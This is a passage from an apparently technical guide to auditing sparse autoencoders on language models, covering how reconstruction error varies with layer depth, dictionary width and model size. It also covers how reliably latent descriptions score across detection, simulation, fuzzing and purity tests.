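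To separate these effects, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the original activation and its reconstruction through only the next $h$ layers, then compared the results as distributions over tokens using KL divergence. At $h = 0$ or $1$, the divergence mostly reflects the local error, and its growth as $h$ increases reflects amplification.

At layers 4 and 8, the reconstruction already differed noticeably from the original. The divergence grew sharply within one or two layers and ended above 11 bits. Layers 12, 16 and 20 started with less divergence but still accumulated a lot. At layers 24, 28 and 30, the divergence started low and barely grew. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal conclude that the later SAEs have both smaller local errors and less amplification, because the starting divergences would have been similar at every depth if only the number of remaining layers mattered.

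Layer 30 gives weak evidence about amplification because only one layer follows it, so the curve cannot change beyond $h = 1$. Layer 24, which has seven layers after it, is a better test. The local comparison is also less reliable if the intermediate distributions come from applying the model's output matrix early, as is common. Those distributions are less meaningful at layer 4, where the activation is still far from a prediction, so the same divergence may reflect different amounts of damage at different depths.

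A large local error means the SAE describes that layer poorly. If the error is small but later layers amplify it, the latents may still describe the layer fairly well, though this can't be confirmed from the patched model's output.

### Whether early layers are always worse

In GPT-2 Small, the fixed-pool certificates were similar across layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The stricter certificates varied more, but only because the number of possible pools differed between layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore treat the Llama result as a case study and don't claim that later layers are better in general.

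Part of the early collapse may come from how Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the Llama SAEs. EleutherAI, which released the SAEs, trained them with an active budget of 192. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal cut this to 64 so that all their models had the same limit, which discards two-thirds of the active latents the decoder was trained to use. They tried other budgets at layer 30, where a larger one made certification easier, but the comparison between layers uses 64 throughout. At layer 4, about 45% of the dictionary never reached the top 64 in 2.24 million calibration tokens, compared with 0.3% at layer 30. Some of those latents may be dead, but others may normally rank between 65 and 192, which the cut removed.

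There is also evidence against this explanation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries that span several layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, and they report that the number of active latents tends to rise through the network and drop near the end. The first-letter latents in the older Gemma Scope SAEs worked best at a lower L0 in early layers than in later ones. Both findings suggest that early layers need fewer latents. But an SAE trained with $k = 192$ may spread an activation over 192 latents even when fewer would suffice. Repeating the sweep at $k = 192$ would show how much the cut matters.

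Published results for SAEs run as trained show no comparable collapse. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports the rise in loss at roughly evenly spaced layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and describes performance as consistent and smoothly varying. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, gives figures for one of these SAEs, near the middle of the 2B model, on its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. The loss is 2.94 nats without the SAE and 3.05 with it, a rise of about 0.16 bits. At layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, also near the middle, the rise was 5.4 bits. The models, texts and SAEs all differ, but depth alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

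A fairer test would use a second set of SAEs on nearly the same model. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 SAEs covering every layer and sublayer of Llama-3.1-8B. If these SAEs also collapsed at layer 4 when run as trained, the model would be a more likely cause than EleutherAI's SAEs.

The position within a layer matters too. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised the loss more than SAEs on the output of an attention or MLP sublayer, although explained variance was similar. They suggest this is because each sublayer adds only a small part of the residual stream, so a large error in its output is still a small error in the total. An auditor therefore can't conclude that an MLP SAE at layer 10 is better than a residual-stream SAE at layer 20 just because it raises the loss less.

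### Descriptions at different depths

A layer with a small reconstruction error can still have latents that are hard to describe. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a description from a latent's direction. They rewarded descriptions that helped a second model write texts that activated the latent, and tested the trained model at five depths of Gemma-2-9B. The input score measures whether a description identifies what triggers the latent. The output score measures whether the description matches the text Gemma writes when researchers amplify the latent. Guessing would give an output score of 33%.

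The input and output scores were both highest at 30% depth and dipped at 50%. The input score then recovered and stayed above 80% at 70% and 90% depth, while the output score kept falling and was lowest at 90%. A description of a latent in a late layer can therefore be accurate about what activates it but wrong about how it affects the model's output.

The dip in the middle was much deeper in Gemma-2-27B:

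| Model and layer | Approximate depth | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 22% | 82.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 48% | 51.0% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 78% | 77.7% | 77.0% |

At layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, the output score is barely better than guessing. Descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about as badly there (40.0% and 39.3%), so the trained explainer isn't the main problem. Llama-3.1-8B shows no drop in the output score between its two layers, but neither layer is as deep as 90% of the way through the model. With 300 latents per layer, each score has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, so small differences between layers are unreliable.

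Effects are hardest to describe in late layers, even though the fewest layers remain there between a latent and the output. This may be because the training rewarded descriptions only for identifying triggers. He and colleagues found signs of a trade-off between describing triggers and describing effects. When they generated more candidate descriptions and kept those that activated the latent most, the output score fell. Triggers and effects may also differ more in late layers, because a latent can respond to the words so far while promoting the words that should come next.

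Two examples from Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest that latents in later layers are easier to describe by the tokens they promote, as VocabProj does. In the first, they gave Llama-3-8B a short argument concluding that Mira, a violinist, is not completely "silent". With the SAE at layer 12, the patched model predicted an exclamation mark, and the vocabulary tokens closest to one latent were fragments like "isses" and "ARRIER". With the SAE at layer 24, it predicted "silent", and the tokens closest to its most relevant latent were "silent", "silence" and "quiet". In the second example, the model patched at layer 24 still predicted the wrong token, although its latents were again related to the right answer.

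Comparing latents with the output vocabulary works better at late layers, where latent directions affect the output almost directly. An unreadable token list at layer 12 is therefore weak evidence that the latent has no meaning. "Silent" describes well what the layer 24 latent promotes, but it doesn't explain how the model got from violinists to silence. At the last layers, an SAE can score well on reconstruction because little computation remains, and its latents may mostly restate the answer.

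The best layer therefore depends on the claim. To show that the model registered the deposit clause, an auditor needs a layer that contains information about deposits and where the description of what activates the latent is reliable. In Gemma-2-9B, that could be an early layer or a late one. To explain how a late latent affects the answer, the auditor would do better to start with its effect on the output than with the texts that activate it. To explain how the clause led to the advice, the auditor needs layers before the answer "don't sign" is fixed, even if reconstruction is worse there.

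### Methods that choose or combine layers

Some methods avoid fixing one layer in advance. RouteSAE trains a small router to pick a layer for each token, together with an SAE shared by all the layers. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a RouteSAE on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and its router picked layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards the router for choosing whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct. Someone who picks a layer by its reconstruction error alone can make the same mistake.

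ScopeSAE instead picks the layer that seems to matter most for the prediction. For each token it computes

$$s_l = x_l \cdot \nabla_{x_l} \log p(\text{next token})$$

where $x_l$ is the activation at layer $l$. To a first approximation, $s_l$ is the fall in the log probability of the next token if $x_l$ were set to zero. ScopeSAE chooses the layer with the highest score and trains a single SAE on the chosen activations. Its choices were spread over all nine layers.

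With 64 active latents, replacing the chosen activations with their reconstructions lowered the model's loss by 0.20 nats. Choosing layers by the model's own top prediction gave almost the same result, so the reduction didn't depend on knowing the correct next token. Zeng and colleagues see the lower loss as an advantage and argue that the SAE removes parts of the activation that don't help the prediction.

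But an explanation should describe the original model, including its mistakes, and by that standard the result is poor. The KL divergence from the original model was about 4.5 times that of an ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11, and the normalised reconstruction error was 0.24 compared with 0.13. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to match the original model's predictions, the KL divergence fell by four-fifths, but prediction got worse, with the loss rising to 0.07 nats above the original model's.

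ScopeSAE's latents may still be useful for generating hypotheses. GPT-4o rated their consistency at 4.44 out of 5, compared with 4.15 for the TopK SAE. A latent might mean different things at different layers, but 87 of the 100 examined drew all their activations from a single layer.

Crosscoders use one shared dictionary for several layers. The ones that McDougall and colleagues released cover layers at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Each latent reads from one layer and can help reconstruct that layer and later ones, which suits a feature that persists through the model. But crosscoders aren't necessarily better than single-layer SAEs. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, only 8.8% of a crosscoder's latents activated on the evaluation text, compared with 97% for the TopK SAE.

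### Running a layer sweep

For most audits, comparing ordinary SAEs at several layers is simpler. It takes the following steps:

1. Write down the claim and set limits on the loss gap and KL divergence before looking at any results. Split the leases into a selection half and a test half.
2. Choose SAEs from one collection, with the same width and the same position within the layer. Run each with the activation rule and budget from its training. If several values of L0 are available, try more than one.
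3. Train a linear probe at each layer to see which layers contain information about the concept.
4. Measure the rise in loss, the KL divergence and the agreement on the most likely token at every layer, using the same leases. Use whole documents, because Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error starts near zero and rises over the first tokens. They also left special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, out of training and scoring. An SAE may reconstruct such a token badly, so treat it the same way at every layer.
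5. Where the final error is large, compare the original and patched activations after one or two further layers. If they are still close, amplification is the likelier cause, and tests of single latents may still be worthwhile. If they already differ, try another SAE.
6. Among the remaining layers, check the relevant latents' descriptions against their triggers or their effects, whichever the claim is about.
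7. Repeat the measurements for the chosen layer on the test half, and report the results for all the layers tried.

If the auditor doesn't split the text, and uses the same text to choose among eight layers and to compute the bounds, the bounds have to allow for the choice. Dividing a 5% chance of error equally among the layers leaves 0.625% for each, which makes Hoeffding's margin about 30% wider. With 10,000 sequences, the margin for the loss gap would grow from 0.21 to 0.27 bits.

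## Allowing for the size of the model

Many of the experiments so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and an auditor's model may be much larger. The size of the language model is easy to confuse with the width of the dictionary, which is set by whoever trains the SAE. Larger models usually get wider dictionaries, so a small model and a large one often differ in both.

### How error falls with width and active budget

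Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the error at the end of training. For a dictionary of width $m$ and an active budget of $k$, it is

$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln m \,-\, 0.042\,\ln k\,\ln m} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

Here $L$ is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so it equals one minus the explained variance. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second doesn't depend on $m$, so it is a floor that no amount of width can lower. The formula gives these errors:

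| Active budget | 131,000 latents | 16.8 million latents | Unlimited width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |

Adding latents shrinks the first term slowly. Halving it takes about 70 times as many latents at $k = 32$ and about 23 times as many at $k = 128$. The formula only holds while $k$ is small compared with the number of entries in the activation, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number.

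Gao and colleagues hadn't expected the error to have a floor. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that an SAE can't model well. Consistent with this, Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary got wider.

They also warn that comparing errors between dictionaries of different widths is unfair. Choosing 32 latents out of 16 million conveys more information about an activation than choosing 32 out of 131,000, so a low error is easier to reach with the wider dictionary.

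For this reason they also tested the latents themselves, mostly on GPT-2 small. Latents from wider dictionaries generally did better on 61 classification tasks, were easier to describe by simple token patterns, and affected fewer output tokens when removed. Raising $k$ also improved classification and reduced the number of output tokens affected, but it made the latents harder to describe.

Wider dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to stop improving grew roughly as $m^{0.65}$, where $m$ is the dictionary's width, so a dictionary 128 times as wide needs about 23 times as much text. If researchers train dictionaries of different widths on the same amount of text, they may underestimate how much extra width reduces the error.

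### Larger models with the same active budget

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They used a layer five-sixths of the way through each model and kept $k$ at 32. SAEs for larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew.

This is the best available evidence on model size, because the model family, relative depth and number of active latents all stayed the same. However, it only covers reconstruction error. Fixing $k$ at 32 may also put larger models at a disadvantage, because if they represent more features on each token, 32 latents cover a smaller share of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether larger models need wider dictionaries, more active latents or both.

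The largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, yet it left GPT-4 only as good as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Loss recovered is likely to make SAEs look especially good on large models, because the same rise in loss is equivalent to losing more compute. But one figure for one model isn't enough to tell whether the share of compute lost increases as models grow.

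Gao and colleagues also report that many of the latents' activations, "especially in GPT-4", didn't yet have a single clear meaning. That suggests descriptions may be less reliable for larger models, but the GPT-2 and GPT-4 SAEs differed in much more than model size.

### Features that form curves

Extra latents can lower the error without representing new features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) consider features that need more than one direction. A model might, for example, arrange the days of the week around a circle. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point on the circle. But an SAE can lower its training loss slightly by using many more latents, each active on a short arc, so that fewer are active at once. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling.

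Tiling can use up latents that would otherwise represent rare features. Suppose a curved feature occurs on 10% of tokens, and one more latent would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.001, which lowers the average loss by 0.0001. If the same latent instead represented a new feature that occurs on one token in 100,000, and lowered the loss there by 1, the average would fall by only 0.00001. Training would favour the curve, even though the SAE already represents it well.

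To work out when this becomes serious, Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

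With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 100 times as wide finds about 25 times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents still found just 3 million features.

The total loss follows a power law whether extra latents are finding new features or tiling old ones, so a smooth scaling curve like Gao and colleagues' can't show which is happening.

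Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem. When they trained SAEs on points from the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05. But when the points were also at different distances from the centre, as they would be if a feature varied in strength, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. They consider this case more realistic.

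Their evidence from Gemma-2-2B is also fairly reassuring. Tiling should produce many latents with almost the same direction, but the Gemma Scope SAEs had few. Some of these SAEs had 10–100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, though in the SAE they examined, those neighbours never activated.

Michaud and colleagues also estimate $\alpha$ from how quickly the latents' frequencies fall with rank in two Gemma Scope SAEs. They measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 and inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5–0.7, which would be well above 0.05. This looks like a mistake, because under their own formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and tiling would not crowd out rare features. The latents' frequencies may also differ from those of the model's features, so this measurement is weak evidence either way.

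### SAE collections that span several model sizes

Newer SAE collections make it easier to study the effect of model size. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each model, it includes residual-stream SAEs at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, with the same four widths (from about 16,000 to 1 million latents) and the same L0 targets (10, 50 and 150).

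Anyone can compare models that differ 100-fold in size while matching depth, width and L0. In their technical paper, McDougall and colleagues show how often latents activate at different model sizes, but their reconstruction and description scores are for the 1B model. There, wider SAEs and higher L0 values improved reconstruction but had little effect on the description scores.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. It is mainly about applications, such as steering and classifying data. For the five dense models, the dictionary is 16 times as wide as the activation, and $k$ is 50 or 100. Under this rule, dictionary width grows more slowly than the parameter count. Qwen3.5-27B has more than 13 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-2B, but its dictionary is only 2.5 times as wide.

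The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has activations with 2,048 entries, the same number as Qwen3-1.7B, so the rule gives both models dictionaries of the same width. The team also released dictionaries four times as wide for the mixture-of-experts models, but with $k = 100$ instead of 50. The narrow and wide versions therefore differ in active budget as well as width.

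### Why most comparisons across sizes prove little

The three models that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal certified seem to show a clear trend. Using the restricted reconstruction raised the loss by 0.20 bits in GPT-2 Small, 0.47 in Gemma-2B and 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. But much else changed too:

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation rule in training | ReLU with an L1 penalty | ReLU with an L1 penalty | TopK with $k = 192$ |
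| Share of layers before the SAE | 50% | 72% | 97% |
| Dictionary width divided by activation size | 32 | 8 | 32 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal draw no conclusion about model size. Differences between SAEs can easily be as large as this apparent trend. The Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which is similar in size to Gemma-2B, raised the loss by only about a third as much as the SAE Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used.

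Task accuracy can mislead in a different way. On WinoGrande, GPT-2 Small scored 51.0% normally and 51.7% with the restricted reconstruction, while Llama-3-8B lost almost nine percentage points. The GPT-2 SAE looks harmless only because GPT-2 was already close to guessing, so it had almost no accuracy to lose.

Explained variance isn't comparable between models either. In many models a few tokens, often including the first one, have extremely large activations, and most of the variance then lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they tested. SAEs reconstruct it almost perfectly, so if its share of the variance is $w$,

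$$\text{total share missed} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{share missed in all other directions}$$

Suppose two SAEs each miss 20% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If $w$ is 0.70 for one model and 0.97 for the other, their explained variances are 94% and 99.4%, even though they reconstruct the other directions equally well. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the explained variance was 99.96%, but the SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

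Leaving out the first token doesn't always solve this. It reduced the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in Qwen-2.5-7B was still 99.7%. It is safer to report the error outside the dominant direction separately.

### A comparison that would isolate size

To find out how model size affects reliability, researchers would need to change the size and control everything else that could affect the result:

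1. Use one family of models with the same architecture and training data, such as Pythia, and at least four or five sizes. A family like this also provides the curve needed to convert a rise in loss into lost compute.
2. Place the SAEs at the same relative depths, and at more than one depth, because the best layer may shift with size.
3. Use the same activation rule throughout. Match L0 across models, then repeat with L0 increasing in proportion to the activation size, in case larger models represent more features at once.
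4. Give every model the same dictionary width in one set of runs, and a fixed multiple of the activation size in another. If reliability falls only in the first set, the larger models probably just need wider dictionaries.
5. Train on the same text until the error stops improving, so that wide dictionaries aren't undertrained.
6. Repeat each setting with at least three random seeds. A difference between sizes means little if it is no larger than the difference between seeds.
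7. Test all the SAEs on the same new text, with the same list of concepts and the same explainer model. Besides the reconstruction error, measure how well the descriptions predict activations and what happens when researchers remove a latent. Running the tests on untrained copies of the models as well would show how much of each score depends on what the models learned.

With five model sizes, two rules for L0, two for width and three seeds, this takes about 60 SAEs at each depth. Gemma Scope 2 provides many of the SAEs for a version with fixed width and L0, but it includes extra seeds for only one combination of width and L0.

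Delisle and Tan used nearly this design to study something else. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of four Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of two sizes each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used the same training text for every SAE, with $k = 64$ and a width of four times the activation size, and repeated the training with several seeds. For each SAE, they took the 50 latents whose removal raised the loss most and checked how many had a close match in an SAE trained from another seed.

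The share with a match was about 10% in each of the three larger Pythia models. It rose from 87% to 92% between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but fell from 56% to 38% between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Size had no consistent effect, and the model family mattered far more. The dominant direction explains much of the difference between families, because SAEs with different seeds reconstruct it using different latents.

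Even this comparison slightly favours small models, because every SAE was trained on the same 5 million tokens. That is about 2,400 tokens per latent for Pythia-70M but 150 for Llama-3.1-70B. If Gao and colleagues' exponent for GPT-4 applied here, the Llama dictionary, which is 16 times as wide as Pythia's, would need about six times as much text.

No published study appears to have fully compared the reliability of explanations across model sizes, so there is no sound way to adjust a small model's description score or miss rate for a larger model. An auditor needs to repeat the checks on the model that gave the advice, and should expect a larger reconstruction error from a bigger model in the same family if nothing else changes.

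## Scoring the written description

Even an SAE with a small reconstruction error can have latents with wrong descriptions. To check a description, researchers give it to another language model, the scorer, and measure how well the scorer predicts the latent's activations from it. A high score is evidence only that the description predicts when the latent fires, since Korznikov and colleagues got similar scores from SAEs with random directions.

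### Four kinds of score

- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.
- **Detection:** the scorer reads a mixture of texts and picks out the ones that activate the latent.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer reads texts with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are on tokens that activate the latent.
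- **Purity:** the scorer rates how clearly each text fits the description (0 for not at all, 1 for partly, 2 for clearly). Researchers drop the 1s and sort the other texts by how strongly they activate the latent. The score is high if the 2s come first. For the order 2, 2, 0, 2, the share of 2s so far is 1, 1 and 3/4 at the three places where a 2 occurs, and the average of these is 0.92.

OpenAI introduced simulation for neurons in 2023. Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing as cheaper alternatives. They estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B, using 100 texts per latent, costs about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation.

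The same description can score differently on different methods. "Legal language" could score well on detection without identifying which words activate the latent. A description that names the right words but not their context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

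### A detection score from ten texts

Take the invented latent that fires on wording that creates an obligation in a contract, with the description "legal language". The scorer sees only the description and these ten texts:

| Text | Actual activation | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant shall pay the rent monthly. | 9.1 | Yes |
| The licensee shall not copy the software. | 8.4 | Yes |
| The borrower must repay the loan by 1 May. | 6.0 | Yes |
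| Members wipe down the machines after use. (gym contract) | 1.2 | No |
| Bring the van back with a full tank. (rental contract) | 0.8 | No |
| Whoever steals a vehicle commits an offence. | 0 | Yes |
| I leave my house to my sister. | 0 | Yes |
| The court dismissed the appeal. | 0 | Yes |
| Simmer the sauce for ten minutes. | 0 | No |
| The striker scored twice after half-time. | 0 | No |

The scorer recognises three of the five activating texts and rejects two of the five non-activating ones. The detection score is the average of these two rates, (60% + 40%)/2, or 50%, which is no better than guessing. Many papers report the AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating text above a random non-activating one. When the scorer only answers yes or no, and ties count as half, the AUC equals the detection score.

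The same description can get a perfect score if the test is easier:

| | Statutes, wills and court reports among the other texts | Only unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong activations | 50% | 80% |
| Strong activations only | 70% | 100% |

For a latent that activates on contracts, the description "legal language" is too broad, because it covers statutes, and too narrow, because it misses plainly worded contracts. The strongest activations reveal neither problem. Weak activations show what the description leaves out, but to show that it is too broad, the test must also include texts that fit the description but don't activate the latent. Researchers have usually run simulation on activating texts alone, which makes it especially easy for a broad description to score well.

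Paulo and colleagues tested more than 500 latents. For each, they used 100 non-activating texts and 100 activating ones, with ten from each tenth of the latent's activation range. Descriptions written from only the strongest examples were better at ruling out non-activating texts, but their overall accuracy was lower because they missed weak activations. In later work, EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations* reports a balanced accuracy (the same average as in the example) of 76%, but says accuracy could fall below 40% for less active latents.

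### How much the result depends on the test

Two teams can score the same SAE and get different results because they chose different texts or models. To measure this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored latents from SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. They aimed for about 250 latents in each experiment and always used Google's Gemini Flash as the scorer. They varied four things, one at a time:

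- the collection of texts, which was the Pile (a large mixed collection), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or code from GitHub
- the random draw, by choosing ten of the latent's 100 most strongly activating texts, five times over, and writing and scoring a new description each time
- the explainer model, which was Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, by comparing each description with three paraphrases of it

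They also compared three types of SAE: BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU. SAE type accounted for at most 3% of the variation they attributed to these five factors, except for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 15%, more than the explainer (9%) or the wording (13%). The paper's text and its table give somewhat different shares, but in both, the four testing choices together far outweigh SAE type. The text collection and the draw accounted for most of the variation in nearly every case, so a small difference between two SAEs, measured on one draw from one collection, is weak evidence that one is better.

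To see whether individual latents kept their scores, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between different latents' scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one latent's score when the test changes. They treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M, then Apertus-8B:

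| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Some of the variation in scores between text collections may be real, since a latent for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia. A random draw shouldn't affect the scores, but it made simulation and purity scores almost useless for comparing latents. Rewording the description usually changed scores little, except for fuzzing scores.

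The effect is clearest when someone picks out the best-described latents. Two lists of ten latents chosen at random from about 240 would share 0.4 latents on average. The top-ten lists for simulation, detection and purity overlapped about that little between two draws. When only the wording changed, the simulation and detection lists for Apertus-8B shared about nine of their ten latents.

Similar descriptions can get very different scores. For one latent, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test texts rather than from changes in the description.

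### What a low intraclass correlation means

The ICC can be low because scores are noisy or because the latents' scores are too similar to tell apart. Suppose a latent's score typically varies by 0.05 between draws. If scores typically differ by 0.10 between latents, the ICC is 0.0100/(0.0100 + 0.0025), or 0.80. If they differ by only 0.03, the ICC is 0.26, even though each score is as precise as before.

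Small samples seem to be much of the problem with detection. On Pythia-160M, the published averages and spreads imply that a latent's detection score varied by about 0.05 between draws, while the latents differed from one another by only about 0.02. With ten activating and ten non-activating texts, a single changed answer moves the score by 0.05, so twenty texts are too few to rank latents this close together.

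Using more texts should help. If the draws are independent and one draw has an ICC of $\rho$, the average of $n$ draws has

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten draws would raise detection's ICC from 0.18 to 0.68 on Pythia-160M and from 0.07 to 0.43 on Apertus-8B. Ten draws would use about as many texts per latent as Paulo and colleagues did.

Fuzzing's poor results may also be due to low variation between latents, since its average score on Pythia-160M was only 0.53–0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Fuzzing agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' work, so this version of the test may be at fault.

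On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score over about 240 latents also changed, from 0.52 on one draw to −0.12 on another. If the texts had been drawn independently for each latent, averages over so many should have differed by only a few hundredths. Something probably shifted the scores across whole draws, and this version of the ICC counts such shifts as inconsistency. But a shift that affected every latent equally wouldn't reorder them, so it can't explain why the top-ten lists changed.

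van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check to run before comparing SAEs:

1. Choose one factor, by default the random draw, and repeat the whole evaluation several times, changing only that factor.
2. Calculate the ICC for each kind of score. Below 0.5, treat the scores as unreliable.
3. Compare the top-ranked latents from each pair of runs. If the overlap is less than twice what chance would give, don't rely on the ranking.

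They also ask researchers to report the text collection, how they chose examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. A stable score is only a minimum condition, because a test can be consistently wrong. Their study used only one scorer and one layer of each model.

An ICC requires many latents, so an auditor with only one can't calculate it. Reporting recall and the false-alarm rate separately, with margins of error, is more useful. If the scorer recognises 80 of 100 activating texts, the 95% margin of error on its recall is about eight percentage points.

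### Looking for counterexamples

Random samples rarely include texts near the boundary of a description. If one text in a thousand is a statute, a will or a court report, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi therefore choose non-activating sentences that resemble the activating ones. They argue that existing descriptions tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity, and they report that these harder negatives expose biases in existing methods. They also build descriptions from separate components and revise them in a branching series, which improved the descriptions.

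He and colleagues trained their explainer by checking whether texts written from a description activated the latent. They give two examples of published descriptions that failed this check. Neuronpedia described one latent as web development instructions, but texts written from that description didn't activate it at all. Texts about the programming language Dart, including the name of one of its packages, activated it strongly. The description of another latent was "third-person singular verbs", but the latent actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Someone reading only the activating examples could easily have accepted either description.

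A counterexample disproves the claim that a latent always follows its description, but it doesn't show how often the description is wrong, since a thorough search may find a strange sentence that no user would write. The auditor can use counterexamples to revise a description from "legal language" to "contractual obligations", but then needs a detection score on new texts to see whether the revision is better.

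### Latents that seem to track reasoning

Counterexamples matter most for ambitious descriptions, such as one that says a latent represents reasoning. Several groups have looked for reasoning latents by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions also contain more phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so a latent that responds only to those phrases would also pass this test.

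*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) describes why an SAE might favour such phrases. Suppose a phrase contributes strength 1 along a single direction, while the reasoning itself has a total strength of 1 spread over 100 perpendicular directions, or about 0.1 in each. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$, the best code drops any component weaker than 0.2 and reduces the others by 0.2, so the phrase keeps a strength of 0.8. The paper's theorem implies that at most about 5% of the reasoning part's expected squared strength remains. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out how an SAE learns its directions, so it only shows that the problem is possible.

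They tested for it in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The models included the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each combination, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into ordinary text, either at the start, at intervals or with some of their usual context.

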